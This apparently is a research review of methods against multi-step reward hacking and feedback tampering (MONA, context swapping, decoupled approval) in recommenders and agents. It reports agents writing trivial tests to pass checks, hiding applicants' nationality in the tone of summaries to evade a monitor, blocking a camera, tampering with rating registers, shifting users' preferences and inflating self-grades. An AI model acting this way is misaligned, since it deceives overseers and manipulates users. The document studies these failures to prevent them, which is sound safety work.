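Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Their agents corrupt an evaluation, evade a monitor or block a sensor. None of them deals with a user whose preferences can change, so the results apply to recommenders only by analogy. The comparison is otherwise clean, because in the main experiments with language models, MONA and the comparison method received the same rewards and differed only in whether training carried later rewards back to earlier actions.

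In the coding experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem, so the agent could make the coding easier by writing trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing such tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA scored lower on the agents' own tests but higher on separate, high-quality tests.

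In the loan test, which involved hidden information, the same model summarized an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent relying on cash flow could average 0.4.

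The ordinary agent scored higher than that while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while MONA's stayed the same. MONA scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality. The monitor may have contributed little to the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it, probably because the model tended to avoid mentioning it even before training.

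The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent is meant to push in one box, but it can push in both if it first blocks the camera with one of them. Here MONA's approval came from calculating how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position. MONA learned to push in one box, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. MONA also unlearned blocking when it started from a policy that always did it, so its success did not depend on never having found the trick.

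In the coding and loan tests, the ordinary agent earned more reward than the MONA agent mostly by cheating. The more serious drawback is that MONA will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be unlikely to learn "Move 37", for example, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose failures they thought could do only limited harm.

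### What poor foresight costs

Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and longer horizons make blocking the camera more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without camera blocking. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it was better at avoiding camera blocking than with very noisy approval.

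Accurate approval can also be unsafe if it predicts the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would collect, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original score. In Bob's case, with three steps left, an overseer who correctly forecast his future ratings would add 200 to the −100 for the first conspiracy video and 20 to the 10 for inaction. The totals are 100 and 30, so the one-step learner would convert him. MONA protects Bob only if the overseer judges the conversion itself to be bad, or at least does not count the ratings that follow from it.

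A related failure appeared in the loan test when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with observed outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model decide on the loan after reading each summary, and used the result in place of the overseer's approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model's decisions according to the applicant's nationality. A platform that based approval on users' later clicks would run the same risk.

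Most real overseers would be neither perfect nor hand-built. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests approval from two simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to the camera trick. The approval is the first probability minus the second. The first two rows of the table come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath checked these data but did not repeat the full training. The last row is Heath's best run with learned approval.

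| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and it failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Most of Heath's settings had only one run. Longer training might restore performance, bring back the cheating, or both. Heath suggests using MONA for recommenders, but expects the main difficulty to be designing an approval signal that captures real value to the user and not just engagement.

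### What a one-step learner can still do

Removing later rewards from training removes the incentive to sacrifice reward now in order to exploit a changed user later, but not the incentive for influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait or flattery. A chat assistant can flatter a user by tailoring a single answer to what it infers about them, and get a good rating at once. MONA has the same limitation. In the coding test, an agent could still cheat in one step by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also gain by tampering with the overseer's approval of its current action.

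Designers can shrink this gap by making each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate. If a step contains a whole conversation, the learner can still do a good deal of persuading within it, even if it optimizes only for that step.

A myopic system can also do lasting harm that doesn't raise its score. Like a system scored by current preferences, it would encourage Derek to become a poet and keep showing Bob conspiracy videos if he already believed them.

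## Does moving learners between groups of users remove the incentive to change them?

Setting a learner's horizon to one step removes its incentive to prepare users for later recommendations, unless something else in training rewards the results of that preparation. Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer loop can restore this long-term incentive even when every learner inside it is myopic. They tried to remove it again by context swapping, which moves the learners between separate copies of the environment.

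### Learners that change their own data

Most machine-learning methods assume that the source of a system's data stays the same. A change in that source is called distributional shift. A crash-prediction system trained on summer driving undergoes this shift when it is first used on snowy roads. The shift is *auto-induced* when the system's own behaviour causes it. Auto-induced shift can be desirable, as when a good collision alarm makes collisions rarer and so changes the data it receives.

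A recommender can cause a shift by changing who uses the platform or what a given person clicks on, and either change can make clicks easier to predict. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Someone who has read a fake story may find it more believable and become more interested in similar ones.

### How an outer loop restores the incentive

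The outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied most closely is population-based training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, such as the size of each update. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Several learners train in parallel for *T* steps, called the interval.
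2. The outer loop measures the performance of each one.
3. It replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent.
4. It makes small random changes to the hyperparameters, and training resumes.

The third step also copies the learners' parameters, meaning everything they have learned, whereas most tuning methods pass on only hyperparameters. Suppose one recommender happens to drift towards a policy that makes its users more predictable. Its own training doesn't reward that policy, because the benefit comes later. But by the next evaluation the recommender has predictable users, so it scores well and the outer loop copies it, without having to identify which earlier action produced the good score.

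Population-based training is still used. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models learning reasoning and tool-use tasks. On all four benchmarks, a population of eight learners outperformed eight independent learners using the same amount of computation. Xu and colleagues ranked the learners on a fixed set of validation tasks, which a model cannot make easier by behaving differently. A platform that ranked recommenders by their own users' clicks would not have this protection.

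### The swapping rule

Context swapping needs as many copies of the environment as there are learners. If there are *N* of each, numbered from 0, then at step *t* learner *i* works in copy

*j* = (*i* + *t*) mod *N*,

where "mod *N*" means that the numbering starts again at 0 after *N* − 1. At every step, each learner observes the copy it is in, acts, collects its reward and moves on, leaving behind any change it has made. With three learners, the rotation looks like this:

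| Step | Copy 0 | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learner 0 | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
| 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 0 | Learner 1 |
| 2 | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 0 |

If learner 0 gives up some reward at step 0 to make the users in copy 0 easier to please, learner 2 gets the benefit at step 1. The outer loop ranks the learners against one another, so learner 0 has lost reward and improved a competitor's score.

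Krueger and colleagues require more copies than steps in the interval, so that no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop next acts. They also require that the copies not influence one another. This second condition is easy to meet in a simulation, but on a real platform the copies would be groups of people, and people in different groups talk to each other and share posts. A change that a learner caused in one group could spread to the next group before the learner moved there.

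### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

To find out whether an algorithm acts on long-term incentives, Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the opponent is whatever action the last learner took in the same environment:

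| Last action in this environment | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's immediate reward by 1/2 and adds 1 to the reward of whichever learner occupies the environment next. Without swapping, the same learner receives both effects, so it earns 0 per step if it always cooperates and −1/2 per step if it always defects.

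In this test, the designer wants to prevent cooperation, because it represents giving up reward now to get easier users later. A myopic learner should always defect, and an algorithm fails if its learners cooperate more often than they defect.

Swapping should help because it reverses which strategy earns more. Suppose a share *p* of the population cooperates, and each learner takes over an environment from a randomly chosen member. On average, a cooperator then earns *p* − 1 and a defector earns *p* − 1/2, so the defector earns 1/2 more whatever the value of *p*. Without swapping, a steady cooperator earns 1/2 more than a steady defector.

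Each learner in the experiment had one adjustable parameter, which set its probability of defecting. Learners trained with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when a good reward follows. They gave no weight to later rewards. The outer loop ranked learners only by their reward on the last step of each interval.

The learners almost never cooperated without an outer loop, but they often did with population-based training, especially in large populations with short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

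Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. That rate passes the test, but the plain algorithm's rate is near zero. The rotation rule may be partly responsible, because learner *i* always takes over from learner *i* + 1. If copying has made the two identical, a cooperator still inherits the benefits of its copy's cooperation. Such chance matches matter more among ten learners than among a thousand.

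### Long-term behaviour from a one-step score

Population-based training produced cooperation even at an interval of one step, which is odd because the outer loop's horizon was then no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was exploiting a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which tends to make its current reward higher. The outer loop copies learners with high rewards, regardless of what caused those rewards.

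In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because of its own earlier defection, while the new copy earns 1/2 because it has taken over a cooperator's environment. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2. The three remaining cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop copies them, and a few steps later all five learners are cooperating again.

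With swapping, a defector in the same example instead leaves the damage to the learner that follows it. If that learner cooperates, it earns −1 and drops to the bottom of the ranking, and the outer loop replaces it with a copy of a defector. Defection spreads until all five learners defect, which is what the designer wants here.

Two further experiments separated the correlation from the effect of a longer horizon. In one, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the interval. Cooperation now appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer horizon caused it. Swapping learners still worked with this outer loop.

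The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, the algorithm behind the polarizing recommender, but with a horizon of one step. The learner acts at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimated reward. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But the learner usually repeats its last action, so it mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. Its estimates can therefore favour cooperation, even though defecting earns more on the current step whatever the previous action was.

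In three of five runs without swapping, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In those runs, its estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed around −0.07. A period of defecting lowered the estimate for defecting, and the learner went back to cooperating. The behaviour persisted when the experiment ran for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. With swapping, no run settled into cooperating most of the time, because a learner's own last action no longer determined the environment it encountered.

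Three in five overstates how often this happens, since ten of the full set of 30 runs, which includes those five, failed. Krueger and colleagues also had to set up the failures by giving the learner one invented memory of defecting after a defection and starting the environment as if the last action had been cooperation. Without this preparation, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment does show that an algorithm with a horizon of one can behave as if it were planning ahead, which supports the warning from Carroll and colleagues that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

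### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the other unit test, the learner's only actions are predictions. At each step it predicts two random numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, with no information to base its predictions on. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for the current step is always (0, 0).

The variance of *y*₂ is always 1. The variance of *y*₁ is *s*σ², where *s* is a hidden state that is either 0 or 1. This means *y*₁ varies randomly in state 1 but is always zero, and so perfectly predictable, in state 0. The learner's prediction for *y*₂ determines the next state, which is 0 if the prediction is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

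A learner can therefore make a deliberately bad prediction now to get an easier problem next time, much as a recommender might accept fewer clicks while it makes its users more predictable. The expected squared error from predicting *c* for *y*₂ is 1 + *c*². Predicting slightly more than 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current step's error and removes σ² from the next step's, so it reduces long-run error whenever σ² exceeds 0.25.

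Ordinary training, which reduces only the current error, pulls the prediction back towards zero. The plain algorithm passed this test, but population-based training often failed it. As before, swapping learners reduced the bad predictions to near the plain algorithm's level.

Both unit tests suit context swapping unusually well, because a learner can act correctly without knowing which copy it is in. Defecting earns 1/2 more reward than cooperating whatever happened before, and zero is the best immediate prediction in either state, so moving between copies puts the learner at no disadvantage. Swapping is harder with groups of people whose tastes differ, because the right action can then depend on the group.

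### A news site whose readers change

Krueger and colleagues therefore also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type *x* has a loyalty *g*ₓ, which determines how often users of that type visit, and an interest *W*ₓ,ₐ in each article type *a*. At each step:

1. A user arrives. The probability that the user is of type *x* is proportional to *e* raised to the power *g*ₓ, so loyal types visit more.
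2. The recommender, which is told only the user's type, puts an article of some type *a* in the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article, most often one of a type that interests them.
4. The loyalty of that user type changes in proportion to its interest in the top article: *g*ₓ increases by 0.03 × *W*ₓ,ₐ.
5. The type's interest in the top article always grows: *W*ₓ,ₐ increases by 0.003, and the simulator then rescales all the interests of that user type so that their squares add up to 1.

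The loyalty rule represents self-selection, in which people stay with a service that suits them and leave one that doesn't. The interest rule represents the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe something they have seen before. Because of the rescaling, when a user's interest in one topic grows, their interest in the others shrinks. Krueger and colleagues call the simulator an extremely crude representation of reality.

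The experiment used twenty recommenders, each a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Each recommender had its own copy of the site, and all the copies started with identical users. Every ten steps, population-based training replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones, this time without changing any hyperparameters.

They measured two kinds of drift. For interests they used the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between a user type's original and current interests. It is 0 if the balance between topics has not changed, and it grows as the balance moves away from where it began. For the user base they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *p*₁(*x*) is the original share of visits from type *x* and *p*ₜ(*x*) is the current share, it is

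Σ *p*ₜ(*x*) ln(*p*ₜ(*x*) / *p*₁(*x*)), summed over all user types.

It is 0 if the mix of users is unchanged, and about 2.3 if users who were spread evenly over ten types are now all of one type.

In twenty matched pairs of trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. Users' interests and the user base also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the user base typically consisted of a single user type.

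These totals are weak evidence on their own, because users in this simulator change no matter what the recommender does, and an accurate recommender may change them faster even without an incentive to. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below about 60 per cent accuracy and more above it. This is better evidence that the outer loop was selecting for changes in users, and that only fairly capable recommenders could take advantage of those changes. The pattern held for other settings as long as the audience started out roughly evenly spread and loyalty changed faster than interests.

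### Swapping on the news site

Context swapping failed here. Combined with population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users drifted. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder.

Krueger and colleagues had not expected moving learners to suit this environment, because the twenty copies diverge over time. Users of type 3 might come to prefer sport in one copy and politics in another. A recommender that stays in one copy can learn which they prefer there, but one that moves at every step is given only the label "type 3" and has to learn one set of recommendations for all the copies.

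Farquhar and colleagues also point out, in their work on path-specific objectives, that swapping weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it, because the rotation eventually brings every learner back to each copy. With twenty copies, a learner returns every twenty steps, or a hundred times in a run of 2,000 steps. It can still benefit from a lasting change to the users, though it shares that benefit with nineteen other learners.

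Farquhar and colleagues also reran the news simulator with 100 random seeds, 2,000 steps per run and ten recommendations at each step instead of one. Swapping slowed the drift in users' interests early in training. But it also made the recommenders more accurate, and by the end interests had drifted more than without swapping. It made no appreciable difference to the drift in loyalty.

Their explanation is that changing environments slows learning at first, and a recommender that has learned little doesn't keep showing people the same thing. Later, the variety acts as regularization, which keeps the model from fitting quirks of one group that don't hold elsewhere. This makes the recommender more accurate, so it shows users their favourite topic more consistently, and in this simulator people grow more interested in whatever they see. If the experiment had stopped early, swapping would have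 seemed to protect users when the recommenders were only slow to learn.

Krueger and colleagues saw no significant change in drift, whereas Farquhar and colleagues saw it fall and then rise. The later experiment had five times as many runs and used more recommendations per step, which may have made smaller effects visible. Swapping didn't leave users closer to their original interests at the end of training in either experiment, but path-specific objectives did in the same simulator.

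Removing the incentive could not have stopped all of this drift, since even random recommendations cause some. Krueger and colleagues think removing the incentive to change people is often better than rewarding a system for keeping them the same, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. On the simulated news site, though, users' tastes narrow simply because the recommender keeps giving them what they like.

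## Does it help to ask for feedback on an action other than the one taken?

In decoupled approval, the system takes one action but learns from an overseer's rating of another, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't automatically improve its own rating. This addresses a gap in short-sighted training, where even a system with a one-step horizon can gain by influencing the rating of its current action. The idea is similar to context swapping, which moves a learner away from the users it has changed so that another learner gets the benefit, but decoupled approval applies it within a single training step.

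*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem using the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings or by shifting the user towards preferences that follow simple rules. The goal is an assistant that serves the user's current preferences and has no incentive to change them.

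### How decoupled approval works

As in MONA, the overseer's approval already reflects an action's later consequences, so the agent can use a one-step horizon. But MONA's overseer rates the action the agent takes rather than a different one.

To keep an action from corrupting its own rating, the agent could describe the proposed action to a person and get a rating before acting. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

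Decoupled approval avoids the wait by drawing two actions from the same policy. Uesato and colleagues call the one for rating the *query*. In the policy-gradient version, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, each step works as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state *s*.
2. It draws an action *a* to perform and, independently, a query *k*.
3. It performs *a*, which leads to a new state *s*′.
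4. It receives the overseer's rating of *k*, which may be corrupted in the new state.
5. It changes the probability of choosing *k* in state *s* in proportion to the rating it received.

If the agent drew only one action and used it for both purposes, this would be ordinary training on approval.

### Why a shared offset cancels

Let δ(*s*, *k*) be the overseer's true rating of the query and c(*s*′) the amount that tampering adds to it. Uesato and colleagues assume that this amount may depend on the state the agent has reached, and therefore on the action it took, but not on the query. For example, a button that adds 10 points to every rating fits this assumption.

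In ordinary training on approval, the agent asks for feedback on the action it takes. It therefore learns to maximize δ(*s*, *a*) plus the average offset that follows *a*, and tampering maximizes this sum if the offset that follows it is large enough.

With decoupling, the average update is the average of

[δ(*s*, *k*) + c(*s*′)] × ∇ log π(*k* | *s*),

where π(*k* | *s*) is the probability of choosing *k* in state *s*, and ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes *k* more likely. Because the agent draws *a* and *k* independently, the average splits into two parts:

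average of [δ(*s*, *k*) × ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] + average of c(*s*′) × average of ∇ log π(*k* | *s*).

The last factor is zero. Weighting each ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) by the probability of *k* gives ∇π(*k* | *s*), and these terms sum to zero over all actions because the probabilities always sum to 1. Only the first part remains, which is the update the agent would get from uncorrupted ratings.

The proof doesn't require the overseer to recognize tampering or penalize it, which is useful because nobody can list in advance every way a capable agent might tamper. But the method only removes the reward for tampering, so an agent may still tamper by accident. It also can't recover information that tampering has destroyed. If an agent overwrites every rating with the same number, no algorithm can learn from the ratings.

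Uesato and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with two actions, honest work and tampering. The overseer rates honest work at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives on that step. The table shows the average ratings when the agent tampers half the time. The last row is for a changed version of the problem, in which tampering raises only the rating for tampering itself.

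| Training and type of tampering | Average rating of honest work | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval, tampering raises every rating | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled approval, tampering raises only its own rating | 1 | 5 |

In the middle row, a query about honest work receives 1 half the time and 11 the other half, for an average of 6. A query about tampering receives 0 or 10, for an average of 5. If the agent tampers in a share *p* of steps, the averages are 1 + 10*p* and 10*p*, so honest work averages 1 point more for any *p*. But individual ratings can differ by 10 points, so the agent may need many of them to detect a difference of 1.

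Uesato and colleagues ran the policy-gradient version of the original problem 100 times from random starting points. The decoupled agent favoured honest work more than 80 per cent of the time in 95 runs, while an agent trained on ordinary approval never did. The decoupled agent failed when it started with such a strong preference for tampering that it hardly ever tried anything else.

### When tampering raises only its own rating

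Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when the agent can take *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise ratings only for queries about the same action. In the last row of the table, a query about honest work always receives 1. A query about tampering receives 0 if the agent has just worked honestly and 10 if it has just tampered. The average for tampering is 5, so training makes tampering more likely.

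The result depends on how often the agent tampers. If tampering makes up a share *p* of its actions, tampering gets an average rating of 10*p* and honest work gets an average of 1, so tampering is rated higher only if the agent does it more than one time in ten. Below that rate, training makes it rarer still. Ordinary approval has no such threshold, because each act of tampering receives the full 10 points. Uesato and colleagues suspect they could extend their guarantee to settings where self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to future work. If they are right, safeguards that keep tampering rare early in training would also make decoupling more reliable.

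Persuading a person can resemble either case. If the assistant encourages a habit of giving high ratings, ratings rise for every query and the offset cancels out. If it changes what the user likes, ratings rise for some queries and fall for others.

Bob's conversion is an example of the second kind. Suppose he rates possible recommendations just after the latest one has taken effect, and is in his influenced state a share *p* of the time. His average rating is then 10 − 110*p* for inaction and −100 + 200*p* for conspiracy content, so conspiracy content rates higher once *p* passes about 35 per cent. If his conversion were permanent, one early video would be enough to make conspiracy content rate higher in every later query.

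An agent can ask about pressing a button without pressing it, but a person has to read a chat reply to rate it, and reading it can flatter or persuade them. The reply can then influence its own rating, whatever the agent did at that step. Asking a different person doesn't solve this if the reply would persuade them too. A recommender might partly avoid the problem by asking whether it should show a kind of content, without showing an example.

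### Q-learning needs a correction

Even when tampering raises all ratings equally, drawing the action taken and the action asked about independently isn't always enough. Q-learning usually chooses the action with the highest estimated rating. While that action is tampering, the agent mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering, so those queries tend to receive the extra 10 points. Queries about honest work come mostly when the agent is working honestly, so they tend to receive no bonus. Over the whole of training, tampering therefore seems to earn better ratings, although neither draw affects the other. A similar correlation led the one-step Q-learner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues built.

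Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making each update inversely proportional to the probability of the query. If the agent asks about one action 5 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, an update for the rarer one is 19 times as large. They prove that this correction makes the differences between the agent's estimates converge to the differences between the true ratings, again provided that the offset doesn't depend on the query.

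The correction made a large difference in the two-action problem. Over 100 runs from random starting estimates, the corrected agent favoured honest work more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs, the uncorrected agent in 15, and Q-learning on ordinary approval in none. The uncorrected agent often learned to work honestly if it started with a low estimate for tampering.

### Collecting apples in REALab

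Uesato and colleagues then tested neural-network agents in a three-dimensional world built with REALab, a platform designed for tampering research (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). REALab delivers feedback through objects in the agent's surroundings, whereas most simulators use a channel that the agent can't touch.

These objects are *registers*, each a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The simulator writes a rating by setting the distance, and the training algorithm reads it back. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings. Another register carries the agent's query to the overseer.

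Moving a block in the feedback register changes the reading no matter which action the agent asked about, so this tampering is close to the shared offset in the proof. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that REALab doesn't fully satisfy their assumption, but it still provides little evidence about actions that raise only their own ratings, which is the more worrying case for people.

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent moves around a large room and collects small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to another room with a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. *Return* is the total of these true rewards, whatever the registers show.

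An episode counts as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differ by more than 10, even if the agent moved the blocks by accident. To estimate the accident rate, Uesato and colleagues included an agent that received the true rewards directly and so gained nothing by moving the blocks. They also tested two forms of imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy a demonstrator, again with secure feedback.

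| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning with correction | 12% | 11.9 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
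| Imitation with secure feedback, both forms | 8% | 14.0 |

The standard agent mostly manipulated the blocks instead of pursuing apples. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent with secure rewards, while the corrected Q-learning agent tampered twice as often. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well with neural networks, but they did not establish the cause.

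When the demonstrator's actions also passed through registers, returns from imitation fell by about half for one form and three quarters for the other. Uesato and colleagues think the main reason is that an accidental knock can shift every later reading. A constant shift turns the demonstrated action into a different one for an imitator, but for an agent learning from approval it adds noise without changing how actions compare.

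### How much does decoupling add?

Even without decoupling, the approval agents tampered far less than the standard agent. With Q-learning, switching to approval and a one-step horizon lowered the tampering rate by 52 percentage points, from 78 to 26 per cent, and adding decoupling with the correction lowered it by another 14 points. With policy gradients, the two reductions were 60 and 12 points. About four fifths of the total reduction therefore came from the switch to approval and a one-step horizon. The Q-learning comparison is cleaner because the standard agent also used a form of Q-learning.

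Decoupling looks more important if the 6 per cent accident rate is the baseline. The approval agents exceeded that rate by 20 percentage points with Q-learning and 12 with policy gradients. Decoupling removed 14 points of the excess with Q-learning and all of it with policy gradients.

Each approval result is an average over two training runs, with the final agents measured over 5,000 test episodes. Uesato and colleagues report that tampering rates varied by less than 3 per cent between runs, and returns on this task by less than 1 point. The reductions in tampering are well outside that range, and so is the rise in return with Q-learning, from 9.5 to 11.9, but the rise with policy gradients, from 13.4 to 13.7, is within it. The standard agent's tampering rates varied by 20 per cent across three runs, so the size of the first reduction is less certain. Two runs are also too few to show whether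 training occasionally fails.

The approval agents did well partly because of where the registers were. They were short-sighted, so they didn't go looking for blocks, but they tampered when their route to the apples happened to pass a register. One collected apples until it reached a register, threw it to get a high reading and went back to the task. If the registers had been far from any useful route, approval alone might have been enough.

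Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random problems, each with ten states and four actions, in which corruption was larger than the true rewards. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80 per cent of its overseer's return. The decoupled policy-gradient agent succeeded in all 1,000 problems, while the agent trained with ordinary approval succeeded in only 35 per cent. Decoupling mattered much more here, probably because an agent moving between ten states constantly has chances to corrupt its feedback. Chat assistants and recommenders resemble this situation more closely, because the person giving feedback is involved at nearly every step.

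Decoupling had little left to improve in a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, where the agent collects some objects and avoids others. The standard agent tampered in 68 per cent of episodes and had a return of 1.6, while the agent with secure rewards tampered in 1 per cent and had a return of 14.1.

| Method on Seek-Avoid | Tampering, ordinary approval | Tampering, decoupled | Return, ordinary approval | Return, decoupled |
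|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 1% | 1% | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Q-learning | 1% | 3% | 10.0 | 13.4 |

In this task, a penalty based on the true and observed rewards had taught the overseer to avoid tampering. Uesato and colleagues attribute the low tampering rates to that overseer. When they used an overseer that was indifferent to tampering, its own policy tampered often, and so did agents trained on its ratings. Decoupling prevents an action from improving its own rating, but it can't correct an overseer that gives high ratings to behaviour that involves tampering.

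### An overseer that had already learned the task

The decoupled agents' returns seem only modestly lower than those of the agent with secure rewards, by about 7 per cent with policy gradients and about 20 per cent with corrected Q-learning. These figures don't include the resources the overseer requires.

Uesato and colleagues built the overseer from the agent that had trained on secure rewards. That agent's network estimates Q(*s*, *k*), the total future reward to expect after action *k* in state *s*. The approval for *k* is this estimate minus the average over all available actions:

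δ(*s*, *k*) = Q(*s*, *k*) − average of Q(*s*, *b*) over all actions *b*.

The decoupled agents learned from an expert that had already mastered the task in a version where tampering couldn't affect its rewards. The standard agent had no such expert, so part of its disadvantage comes from weaker feedback. A developer who had rewards that were safe from tampering could train on them directly. The experiment is good evidence that decoupling protects accurate ratings from this kind of corruption, but it doesn't test whether people could provide accurate ratings.

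People would struggle to give this feedback because most of the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than anyone could rate. The overseer must also judge the long-term effects of an action the agent may never take, which Uesato and colleagues think could be harder than judging an action whose results are visible. Heath's test of MONA suggests that much can go wrong, since the agent rarely did the task as intended once learned approval replaced ideal approval.

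Some of this human feedback may be unnecessary. Uesato and colleagues mention earlier systems that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of it. They also suggest having people rate larger actions, such as going to a particular place, instead of individual motor commands. Larger actions are easier to judge and require fewer ratings, but each one gives the agent more opportunity to tamper while carrying it out, which makes decoupling more necessary.

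### Language models and their ratings

Recent experiments with language models have tested related ways of separating behaviour from feedback. Africa and Ting (*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, 2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answer. In one version the grade was the reward, and in another the model also graded itself but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

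Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the model's average grade for its own work minus its actual accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For one-sentence summaries of news articles, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. They attribute the remaining 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence, since inflated grades no longer earned any reward. Llama's summaries were also less accurate when it set its own reward, at about 0.05 compared with about 0.20 under external scoring alone.

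This is a simpler remedy than decoupled approval. The external measure still scores the answer the model gave, but it does so by comparing summaries with reference texts, so the model can't raise its score through persuasion, as it could with human approval. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades don't affect its reward.

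The loan test in the MONA experiments is closer to decoupled approval. Farquhar and colleagues call the version with a frozen decision-maker conceptually related to it, because the agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later behaviour. The agent still learned to sway the frozen copy.

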